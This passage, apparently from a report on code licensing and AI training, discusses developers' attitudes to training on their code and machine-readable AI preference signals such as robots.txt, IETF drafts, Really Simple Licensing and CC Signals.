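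*The BigCode Project Governance Card* reports that most participants at workshops and meetings in early 2023 felt neutral to positive about training on their permissively licensed data. Some people who wanted to withdraw their code thought it unfair to use it without payment. Others worried that it contained personal information or thought it was too poor to be useful. Many participants came from open-data events and research groups, so they were probably more favourable than programmers in general.

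In a larger survey, which *DevLicOps* (2025) cites, only 68 of 574 developers (11.9%) had any formal training in copyright law or the legal implications of code-generating models, and just 16 had received it from their employer. Many developers have probably chosen a licence without studying what it permits, so their choice is good evidence of what they allowed but weaker evidence of what they wanted.

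### Signals that software can read

An owner can also state a preference about AI without changing the licence:

| Signal | What it expresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which parts of a website a crawler may visit | Widely used, but voluntary |
| IETF AI preferences | Whether automated systems may use the content | Unfinished draft |
| Really Simple Licensing | Terms for AI use, which can include payment | Version 1.0 published |
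| CC Signals | Expectations such as attribution | In development |

Large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, say their crawlers obey robots.txt. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also promise to follow it. But the file applies only to crawlers that visit web pages, and a developer who clones repositories through Git, or copies them from an archive, may never read it. It also isn't copied with the code, so a fork on another site falls under that site's robots.txt.

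The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is working on a more precise vocabulary. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August 2026 draft, warns that its contents do not reflect the working group's consensus. The group had planned to finish that month. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists a companion draft, on attaching preferences to web content, as expired. According to minutes from a March meeting, the group had removed disputed terms about search and AI output and is not creating any technical means of enforcement.

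Really Simple Licensing, which lets websites publish machine-readable terms for AI companies, reached version 1.0 in December 2025, according to *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025). It suits publishers who want to sell access, but a developer who has released a parser under the MIT licence has already given everyone free access and would find it hard to charge for the same files.

CC Signals began as a way to express preferences, including a preference for credit. Creative Commons now argues in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) that attribution "must be a requirement". It rejects the claim that models cannot give credit, and blames design choices for the lack of it. It plans to demonstrate attribution first in systems that retrieve documents to answer a question. This would suit a coding agent that copies a function from a repository it has just opened, since the agent can read the author's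 name and licence there.

Software may be easier to label than most other works. A contributor to *Creative Commons launches CC Signals*, another thread on the OSI's forum, noted that one can, at least ideally, track the owners and preferences for every file in a repository, whereas a typical picture online has no copyright notice. A preference file in the repository would also be copied into forks, unlike robots.txt.

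Like a rights reservation in the EU, these signals do not withdraw permission the author has already given under the MIT licence. A developer who respects a "no training" signal on MIT code does so voluntarily, as BigCode did when it let authors withdraw permissively licensed code. A signal asking for credit on Unlicense code would also be only a request. The MIT licence's notice condition better protects an author who mainly wants credit.
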